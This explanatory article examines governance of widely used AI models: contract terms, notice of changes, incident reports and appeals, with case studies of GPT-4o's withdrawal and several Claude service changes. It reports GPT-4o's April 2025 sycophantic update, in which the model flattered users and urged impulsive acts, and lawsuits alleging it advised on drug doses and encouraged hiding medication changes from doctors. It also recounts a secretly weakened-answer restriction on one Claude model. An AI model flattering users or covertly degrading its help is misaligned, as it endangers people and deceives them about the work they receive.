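# Governing a general-purpose AI model that society depends on: audits, notice of changes, incident reports and appeals

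## What changes when many people rely on one AI model

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build it into many different products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A handful of private companies train the most widely used models, which people now use for schoolwork, programming, customer service and office paperwork. Governing such a model means deciding what the company owes the people who depend on it: whether outsiders may examine the model, whether the company must tell users about changes and disclose accidents, and whether people it bars from using the model can appeal. For most users, the answers are still mainly in contracts that the companies write, although lawmakers in the EU and California have begun to add rules.

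### From developer to user

Older AI systems mostly did one job. A bank would train one model on past loans to score loan applications and another to detect fraud. A general-purpose model is trained differently, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026). Its makers hide words in text and train the model to fill in the blanks. The model develops an internal representation of language that it can use for tasks nobody trained it to do. Anyone with access can then steer it with written instructions, or adjust it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The same model can write a children's story, draft a legal document and help with code.

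The developer (EU law says "provider") is the company that trains the model and controls access to it. It usually sells the model both as an app and through a programming interface, or API, which lets another company's software send text to the model and receive an answer. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own product or decisions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the business contract for Claude, expressly allow customers to use it to power products for their own users, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, granted the same right in its May 2025 business agreement. A patient who types a question into a clinic's chat window may therefore be using a model whose name she never learns, made by a company she has no contract with.

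Responsibility weakens along this chain. Anthropic's business terms require deployers to judge whether the model's answers suit their purpose and to warn their users to check factual claims. But deployers often know little about how the model was built. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer may not know what the fine-tuning is for.

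### How much people use these models

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

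Firms use the models heavily too. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) that OpenAI counts 2.5 million businesses among its customers. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reports that Google sold more than 8 million paid seats of Gemini Enterprise, its workplace version, within four months of launch. API traffic gives some idea of how much other software now relies on the models. Developers measure it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and, by OpenAI's count, more than 15 billion a few months later. Google's handled close to 32 billion a minute in October 2026, 40% more than three months before.

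Government use is harder to measure. Carahsoft, which resells software to US agencies, keeps OpenAI's business agreement among its contract documents. This shows one way agencies can buy OpenAI's services, but not how much they use them.

The companies reported all of these figures themselves. Weekly and monthly counts can't be compared directly, and one person can appear in both. The figures also measure use rather than reliance, so somebody who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as somebody who runs a business on the model. A better measure would be how much work stops when the model is unavailable for a day, which none of the headline figures show.

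### What reliance does to the relation

Switching to another model takes work. A deployer writes instructions for a particular model, tests its answers and trains staff around how it behaves. Another model will respond differently to the same instructions. The deployer has to run its own tests again because, as Wang and colleagues note, scores on general benchmarks often have only a tenuous connection with performance on a specific real task. Switching can also cost money. Under OpenAI's 2025 business agreement, a customer that had committed to a minimum spend and left early, for any reason other than "cause", immediately owed the unpaid remainder. Private users have less to lose, mostly saved conversations and habits, but they too are becoming more tied to their provider. OpenAI now lets people sign in to other companies' apps, such as the note-taking service Notion, with their ChatGPT account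 and use their ChatGPT allowance there, a convenience they would lose by leaving.

A fault in a shared model also reaches all its users at once. If a model with a billion users gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of them, a million people receive one. If instead 0.1% of all answers are harmful and each person asks ten questions a week, the model gives ten million harmful answers a week. Just under 1% of users (1 − 0.999¹⁰), or about ten million people, receive at least one that week.

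A shared model makes as many errors as a thousand smaller models with the same error rate would make between them, but its errors are more likely to fall on the same people. For example, a good candidate might apply to three employers that each screen CVs with software that wrongly rejects 0.1% of good candidates. If the three programs err independently, the chance that all three reject her is one in a billion, so among a billion such candidates, about one would be rejected everywhere. If all three employers use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in a thousand, and a million would be rejected everywhere. Real cases lie in between, since employers give the model different instructions. A low error rate is therefore less reassuring in a shared model than in a separate one. The same is true of outages, which bank supervisors already treat as a danger of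 shared suppliers.

The developer can also change the service on its own, because the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. It can swap in a new model, change the settings, tighten a filter or route some requests elsewhere, all under the same service name. A behaviour change is any such change in what users get from the same named service. API customers can often ask for a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of the model, for as long as the developer keeps it running. App users mostly get whatever the developer is running that day.

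Finally, only the developer can see everything that happened. A user sees only her own conversation, and a deployer sees only the traffic through its own product. After a bad answer, neither can tell whether it was chance, the result of a new setting, or a fault that affected thousands of others in the same hour. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to reverse engineer their services, though their consumer terms make an exception where the law protects the practice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let business customers request reports by an independent auditor once a year, but those reports covered security controls, and the customer had to keep them confidential.

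### What the contracts provide

Most private users outside Europe start with a standard contract, such as OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) or Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). The table compares these contracts with Anthropic's terms for businesses.

| | OpenAI, consumers | Anthropic, consumers | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or ending the service | May change it from time to time; gives advance notice before discontinuing it | May modify, suspend or discontinue it at any time without notice; tries to give notice before ending a service | Must give 30 days' notice to end the contract without cause |
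| Changing the terms | 30 days' notice if the change materially harms the user | Continued use after posting or notice counts as agreement | 30 days after posting or notice; at once if the law has changed |
| Grounds for suspension | Breach; legal need; use that could cause risk or harm to anyone | Suspected breach; legal need | Risk to the service; breach by the customer or any of its users; legal bar; a material rise in cost; loss of a supplier |
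| Most the company will pay | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, with an exception for certain third-party claims |

OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes to its legal terms, but that promise does not apply if it makes the model terser, more cautious or worse at arithmetic. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI did undertake to tell business customers when an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. They then had five business days to decide whether to give notice and leave. The wording is unclear about whether a customer who left this way still owed its minimum spend. OpenAI has since replaced that agreement, but according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, the August 2026 terms still include the non-cancellable minimum and a liability cap of twelve months' spending.

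The caps are low. A person who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic, and a person who pays nothing could recover at most $100 from either. Both companies also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, which would probably be most of the damage to a business that relied on a wrong answer. The suspension clause may matter more to deployers. Anthropic can cut off a whole business because one of its users broke the rules, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. It does commit to reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

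Both developers also tell users, in effect, not to rely on them. OpenAI's terms forbid consumers to treat the model's output as a sole source of truth, or to use output about a person to make decisions on credit, jobs, housing or medical care. These terms are in tension with the company's announcement, quoted by CTV News, that it had passed one billion users and that people use the technology more deeply as they gain confidence in it.

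Some of these terms have good reasons behind them. A company could hardly offer the service if it owed full damages for every wrong answer to a billion people, most of whom may pay it nothing, and Anthropic says so explicitly in its terms. A security fix cannot wait thirty days, and advance warning of a new filter would help the people it is meant to stop. Consumer law can also override parts of these contracts, and OpenAI has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. These reasons justify acting quickly and limiting damages, but they do not explain why users should be told nothing afterwards.

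### Four duties

Proposals to give users more than the contract does tend to come down to four duties.

In an *audit*, someone outside the company checks its model, practices or claims against a stated question or standard. Audits address the problem that only the developer can see what happened, by letting an outsider examine the records.

*Notice* means telling users about a change in the model's behaviour, before it happens where possible. The developer can still change the service unilaterally, but advance notice lets a deployer test the new version or switch to another service before its own customers see the difference.

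An *incident report* is an account of a harmful or dangerous event that the company sends to an authority or publishes within a set time. Incident reports are useful because a fault in the model reaches everyone who relies on it. A hospital that learns of a failure at a bank can switch off the same function before the fault affects a patient.

An *appeal* is a request to have a decision reviewed, first by the company and then, where possible, by someone independent of it. Appeals matter because a person who loses an account loses what she built there, and switching to a rival does not restore it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some form of appeal against suspension, handled by the company itself.

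Not everyone would put such duties on the developer. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because its uses have no common purpose and therefore no common risk. Rules for the model itself end up relying on technical features, such as its size or the computing power behind it, which are poor guides to harm in a classroom or a courtroom. They would rather regulate particular uses and look at the whole chain that leads to a harm. This is a strong objection to audits, since an auditor needs to know what the model is supposed to be good or safe for. It is a much weaker objection to notice and incident reports, because a deployer cannot announce a change that the developer never mentioned, whatever the use.

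### Can users simply leave?

The main objection to all four duties is that competition already makes them unnecessary. If ChatGPT gets worse, people can switch to Gemini. If no hosted service is good enough, a deployer can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Nobody else can alter or withdraw a copy that runs on the deployer's own machines, but the deployer has to pay for the machines and install its own fixes.

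Some evidence supports this. OpenAI reached one billion users later in 2026 than it had planned, and CTV News, citing US media, connected the delay with stronger rivals. Developers also seem willing to try new models quickly. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google's chief executive, Pichai, told investors that developers' use of Gemini 4 Argon grew three and a half times faster in its first week than their use of Gemini 3 had. OpenAI even gave a session at its 2026 developer conference to Higgsfield, a company whose software agents choose which model to use.

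But a rival's growth is weak evidence that people can leave. ChatGPT gained roughly 400 million weekly users in the same year that Gemini gained 350 million monthly ones. Much of Gemini's growth could have come from newcomers or from people who use both. The right to leave also doesn't help people who never chose the model, such as a job applicant whose CV three employers ran through the same model.

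Better evidence would come from watching what customers do after something goes wrong. After a behaviour change that many users disliked, researchers could count how many had left three months later and how many of those came back. They could ask deployers how many weeks it took to move to another model, what the move cost, and whether the new model did as well on their own tasks. They could also ask how many deployers keep a tested open-weight model in reserve, since customers can't rely on a fallback they haven't tried. If competition disciplines developers, some company should be offering longer notice or a higher liability cap to win customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's caps for consumers differ by six months' payments, but both are $100 for anyone on a free account.

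## The withdrawal of GPT-4o: how much notice users get

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired it from the app, 15 days after announcing the date. Six months earlier Sam Altman had promised users "plenty of notice". Developers who had built software on other versions of GPT-4o got three to six months' notice.

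### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all under the same name. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake. OpenAI tunes a model by scoring its answers and training it to produce more of the kind that score well. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the main score, which had been holding flattery in check.

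OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new score, it recorded whether people liked an answer when they read it.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future. It gave no notice of the reversal either, but delaying it to give notice would probably have helped no one.

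### August 2025: removed and restored

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Users lost the old models as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts, and their old conversations reopened in GPT-5.

Customers who paid more got better terms. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the journalist Joanna Stern that subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could keep the old models for 60 days. Enterprise customers also kept them, and OpenAI promised developers advance notice before it removed any model from the API, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*.

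Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was a simpler product. This reasoning had some merit, because the old menu listed names like GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini for people to choose between, and Willison points out that many stayed on a default model that was by then a year old.

After a day of complaints, Altman said that GPT-4o would return for subscribers. On 12 August he wrote that it was back for all paying users and added, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Heath's *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* reports that Turley conceded that removing it so abruptly had been "a miss".

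### Fifteen days

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it told subscribers that they could keep using GPT-5 for at least three months, as 9to5Mac reported. The same month, it told developers that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, a version of GPT-4o tuned for chat, from the API in February. A spokesperson told VentureBeat (2025) that the company had no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the same day as GPT-5. GPT-4o's users, who had the explicit promise, therefore got 15 days to prepare, compared with about three months for GPT-5's users.

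| Model and where people used it | Announced | Withdrawn | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, free and Plus accounts | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | About 3 months |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, paying users | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
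| Oldest GPT-4o snapshot in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose. The last two rows, from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, suggest that the company has since started giving more notice.

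OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises API customers at least six months' notice before generally available models are withdrawn, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat. OpenAI may withdraw preview models, which it releases for early use, with as little as two weeks' notice, and it advises developers not to run critical business on them unless they can move at short notice. If safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal, it gives as much notice as it reasonably can. ChatGPT subscribers got about as much notice of GPT-4o's withdrawal as OpenAI gives for a preview model, although GPT-4o had been the default for over a year. OpenAI's consumer terms provide for advance notice but set no minimum length.

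The separate timetable for chatgpt-4o-latest mattered because that name gave developers the version of GPT-4o running in ChatGPT. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to put that version's improvements into a dated snapshot. Wu found that it had not done so by August 2026, when the newest GPT-4o snapshot dated from November 2024. On 29 January OpenAI told ChatGPT users that nothing was changing in the API "at this time". It had announced no new API retirements that day, but the closest match to the model they knew was due to be removed from the API four days after GPT-4o left the app. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own copies through the API.

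### Who lost it

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly ChatGPT users, who numbered more than 800 million at the time, the figure would be about 800,000. Both figures are for a single day, so the number who used GPT-4o at least once a week must have been higher.

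The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could use the model menu. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. The #keep4o movement made this objection in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) and was right on this point. Still, most subscribers had evidently switched to other models, either by choice or because they never used the menu.

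Evidence about the affected users comes mostly from those who protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts on X from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. One person who used it as a creative partner called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate their feelings for an audience.

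Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users complained about the quality of the replacement and the way OpenAI had made its decisions, as well as the loss of a familiar companion. But Wu collected only posts with the campaign's hashtag, and people who had switched to GPT-5 without minding had little reason to use it. The two studies are good evidence of what the protesters cared about, but not of how many GPT-4o users felt the same.

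The campaign's own survey of 604 people is even weaker evidence. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 47% said that their therapist viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view. But the campaign's survey will mostly have reached people who wanted to save the model, and it did not ask the therapists themselves. The campaign also overstated other people's research. It said that Lai had proved the revolt was mathematically predictable and that losing the model caused a "neurological" bereavement. Lai had analysed posts, without studying users' brains, and described the statistical links as associations rather than causes.

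It is also unclear how much worse the replacements were for these users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which set out to test the complaint that newer models were cold, found no earlier published study that had measured this. OpenAI's records of cancellations after 13 February could partly answer the question.

### OpenAI's reasons, and the case for speed

OpenAI said in January that it was retiring GPT-4o mainly because few people still used it and because newer models now offered what GPT-4o's users had asked for, including more warmth, better help with creative work and a choice of tone. It said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. It did not mention safety or the lawsuits.

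By the day OpenAI retired GPT-4o, several wrongful-death suits had named the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*. More followed, including one from the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died in May 2025 after combining kratom, Xanax and alcohol. They allege that ChatGPT refused to answer his questions about drugs until GPT-4o was released and began advising him on doses. OpenAI replied that he had used an earlier version that is no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). By June 2026 the company faced at least 18 related suits in one coordinated California proceeding, IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports. OpenAI is contesting these allegations or has yet to answer them in court.

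Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, died on 12 February 2026, the day before GPT-4o's retirement. Her parents allege that the model drew up a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medicine and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). If the allegations are true, the notice period kept a dangerous model available until after her death. Whether removing it on 29 January would have saved her depends on when she got the advice and what she would otherwise have done.

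VentureBeat reported that an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon went further and argued that GPT-4o was bad for the people campaigning to keep it, and that they fought for it because it had become so good at pleasing them. That may be true of some users, but it doesn't explain the complaints from people who had built their work around the model.

Withdrawing a model abruptly has its own risks. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that some users were losing a support system and might grieve as they would for a friend. People who depend too heavily on a model may cope worst when it suddenly disappears.

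OpenAI did not argue that 15 days balanced these dangers, and its conduct does not suggest an urgent safety problem. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, it acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", yet it brought the model back for subscribers and kept it for six more months. It then left GPT-4o running for business customers until April and kept older snapshots in the API. OpenAI could have given ordinary users the three months that GPT-5's users got, unless GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep, in which case even 15 days was too long.

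### What Anthropic and Google promise

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also gives each new model a tentative earliest retirement date, usually a year after release. These dates apply to the API and some cloud platforms, not the Claude app. In 2025, Anthropic gave 189 days' notice to users of Claude Opus 3, but every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice.

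Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown date for many models and says that Google will give the exact date "with advance notice", but it sets no minimum notice period. In September 2026 Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users while continuing to serve existing users "until further notice". This approach would have suited GPT-4o fairly well, because people who relied on the model could have kept using it while nobody new became attached.

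In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, even after retirement, for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. Anthropic's reasons include the loss to users who value a particular model, the needs of researchers, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this was more than any other lab had done.

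Storing a model's weights is cheap, but it doesn't give users access to the model. Anthropic says the cost of running models for the public rises roughly in line with the number of models. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic made an exception for that model, which paying users could still choose in the app after its retirement in January 2026. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models.

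### What a duty of notice would have changed

A legal requirement to give ChatGPT users 90 days' notice, with the same safety exception that OpenAI applies to developers, would have made the biggest difference in August 2025. OpenAI could still have made GPT-5 the default, but it would have had to leave GPT-4o in the menu. People could have compared the two on their own work before losing GPT-4o.

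In 2026, an announcement on 29 January would have kept GPT-4o available until 29 April. Or OpenAI could have kept the February date by telling users in mid-November 2025, around the time it told developers about chatgpt-4o-latest. That would have caused OpenAI little difficulty if it had already decided to withdraw the model. It may not have decided by then, since it says it waited for improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 came out only in December.

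OpenAI has not said how much it would have cost to run the model for another 75 days. It kept GPT-4o running for business customers for 49 of those days anyway, so the extra expense over that period would mainly have been computing power for subscribers' conversations. The risk to users' safety may have been a bigger drawback than the expense. At 100,000 users a day, 75 days comes to 7.5 million days of use, and nobody has published an estimate of how much more harm GPT-4o would have done over that time than its replacement.

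A safety exception would deal with the worst cases, provided the developer had to invoke it openly and give its reasons. Otherwise a company could cite safety whenever an old model became expensive to run. If previews were exempt from the notice rule, a company could also avoid it by calling a model a preview. Google ran Gemini 3 Pro as a preview for less than four months before replacing it with another preview, and an exemption would encourage more of this.

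The campaign wanted GPT-4o restored or its weights released so that anyone could run it, so notice would not have satisfied it. Meeting those demands would require a much stronger duty, such as having to get a regulator's approval before abandoning a service. A rule about retirements also would not have covered the April 2025 update, in which OpenAI changed the model's behavior but kept its name.

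## Claude's unannounced changes: notice when behaviour shifts

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of three episodes with its Claude models: server faults in 2025, changes to its programming tool in early 2026, and a restriction that it deliberately hid from the people it affected. A rule about retirements would not have covered these episodes either.

### Server faults, August and September 2025

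Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. One began on 5 August 2025, when the company mistakenly started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour two days later.

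The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious errors in code. The third came from new software for choosing words. A language model calculates how probable each next word is and picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. The new software exposed an old bug that sometimes excluded the most probable word. An earlier workaround had been hiding this bug by accident, but Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem.

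Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

By 9 September, five weeks after the Sonnet 4 fault began, Anthropic's status page listed it with its dates. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the notice, in which Anthropic said the fault affected "a small percentage" of requests. That was fair for most of the month, but it gave little idea of how many people were affected. In its full explanation on 17 September, Anthropic reported that about 30% of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong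 server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was making Claude worse to save computing power. Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The faults it described are consistent with that claim, but users cannot check it.

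### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next episode involved deliberate changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three of them:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.
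- On 26 March it began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, so that resuming them would be faster and cheaper. Claude Code should have done this once per session. Because of a bug it did so again at every later turn, and the model repeated itself and lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

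Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the product and later added reminders that users could choose a higher setting, but most people stayed on medium. The company's tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, and it had judged the extra speed worth the loss, but many users disagreed.

The bug was harder to find because it got past human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it difficult for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. Meanwhile, according to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and some users said the company's response had left them feeling "gaslit".

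On 23 April Anthropic published its explanation and reset every subscriber's usage limits. It promised to test each change to Claude Code's standing instructions more broadly, to introduce risky changes gradually and to explain product decisions on a new social media account. These promises are useful, but Anthropic did not commit to telling users before it changed a default or an instruction.

### The lawsuits

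A subscriber then sued for compensation. Varona's *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (2026) reported in July that the proposed class action, filed in a California federal court, accuses Anthropic of reducing subscribers' access to Claude and making technical decisions that lowered its quality. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes what appears to be the same suit. The plaintiff, Isabelo Pascual, wants to represent people who subscribed directly between 4 March and 6 May. He relies on the faults Anthropic acknowledged and on a separate change on 26 March that used up subscribers' allowances faster at busy times. Anthropic raised the limits and dropped the busy-hours rule on 6 May, but the suit alleges that it refunded nobody for the earlier weeks.

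In early August the case was still a proposed class action, so no judge had yet allowed Pascual to sue on other subscribers' behalf. Anthropic's consumer terms, which let it modify the service without notice, could be a serious obstacle for him. Anthropic's own explanation supplied the suit with dates and causes that a customer could hardly have established alone. A company that expects to be sued over such an explanation may publish less next time.

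A separate case, about how much subscribers could use Claude rather than how well it worked, has got further. In *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), customers allege that Anthropic misled them about its Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic advertised "5x or 20x more usage" than a cheaper plan, but those multiples applied to each five-hour session, and weekly caps rose by less. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that on 6 November 2026 the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, let claims for deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract go ahead and dismissed others.

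Anthropic had pointed to explanations elsewhere on its website, but Tse found them too far removed from the main sales pages to justify ending the case at this stage. The ruling suggests that a company can't rely on a disclosure that customers are unlikely to see, though it concerns advertising rather than changes to a model and does not decide whether Anthropic misled anyone.

### The restriction on AI development, June 2026

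Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with a 319-page system card reporting the model's safety tests. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with some work on developing advanced AI models, such as designing specialised chips or building the systems that train large models. Users would not be told when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

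Press accounts disagree about what Anthropic hid. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Fable 5 silently switched these users to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gave a similar account and added that the model's documentation did not disclose the restriction.

The original system card contradicts both accounts. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. It stated that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model as it ran. According to the passage, users could see the restrictions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to train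 another model on Claude's answers), and only the restriction on AI development was hidden. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first version of this safeguard altered Claude's capabilities while it ran.

The mix-up probably arose because the remedy was to switch to a weaker model. On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. From that week, the app would send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and show the user a message. Software using the API would receive a refusal with a reason.

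Anthropic gave several reasons for the restriction itself. In the system card it wrote that it did not want to help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, and that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic also wanted to protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

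Anthropic gave a more practical argument for secrecy in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so the filter has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and block less legitimate work by mistake. The company concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

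Critics mainly replied that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, who called the hidden limits "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called them "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that the restrictions, and especially their secrecy, would hold back academic research. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer might discard a good idea because the code failed, or publish a test of Fable 5 that measured the restriction instead of the model.

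When Anthropic reversed course and made the filters visible, it rightly warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined them. But hiding a filter makes its false alarms much harder to correct. If a legitimate request triggers a visible filter, the user can complain, but a user who gets a quietly weakened answer will probably blame the model or their own prompt. Anthropic could therefore have believed that its hidden filter made few mistakes partly because users couldn't report them.

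Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, and that this would increase the company's power. Making the restriction visible does not address his objection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to limit this work, even if some were commercial, but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake.

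### What a snapshot keeps fixed

A dated snapshot mainly fixes the model's weights, and most of the changes to Claude happened elsewhere, so a snapshot gives less protection against unannounced changes than it seems to.

| Layer | What it does | Example | Does a snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes |
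| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Claude Code's word limits, April 2026 | No, but API customers can write their own |
| Effort setting | Controls how long the model reasons | Claude Code's lower default, March 2026 | No, but API customers can set it where the model offers a choice |
| App software | Decides which parts of a conversation reach the model | Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | No, but API customers can build their own |
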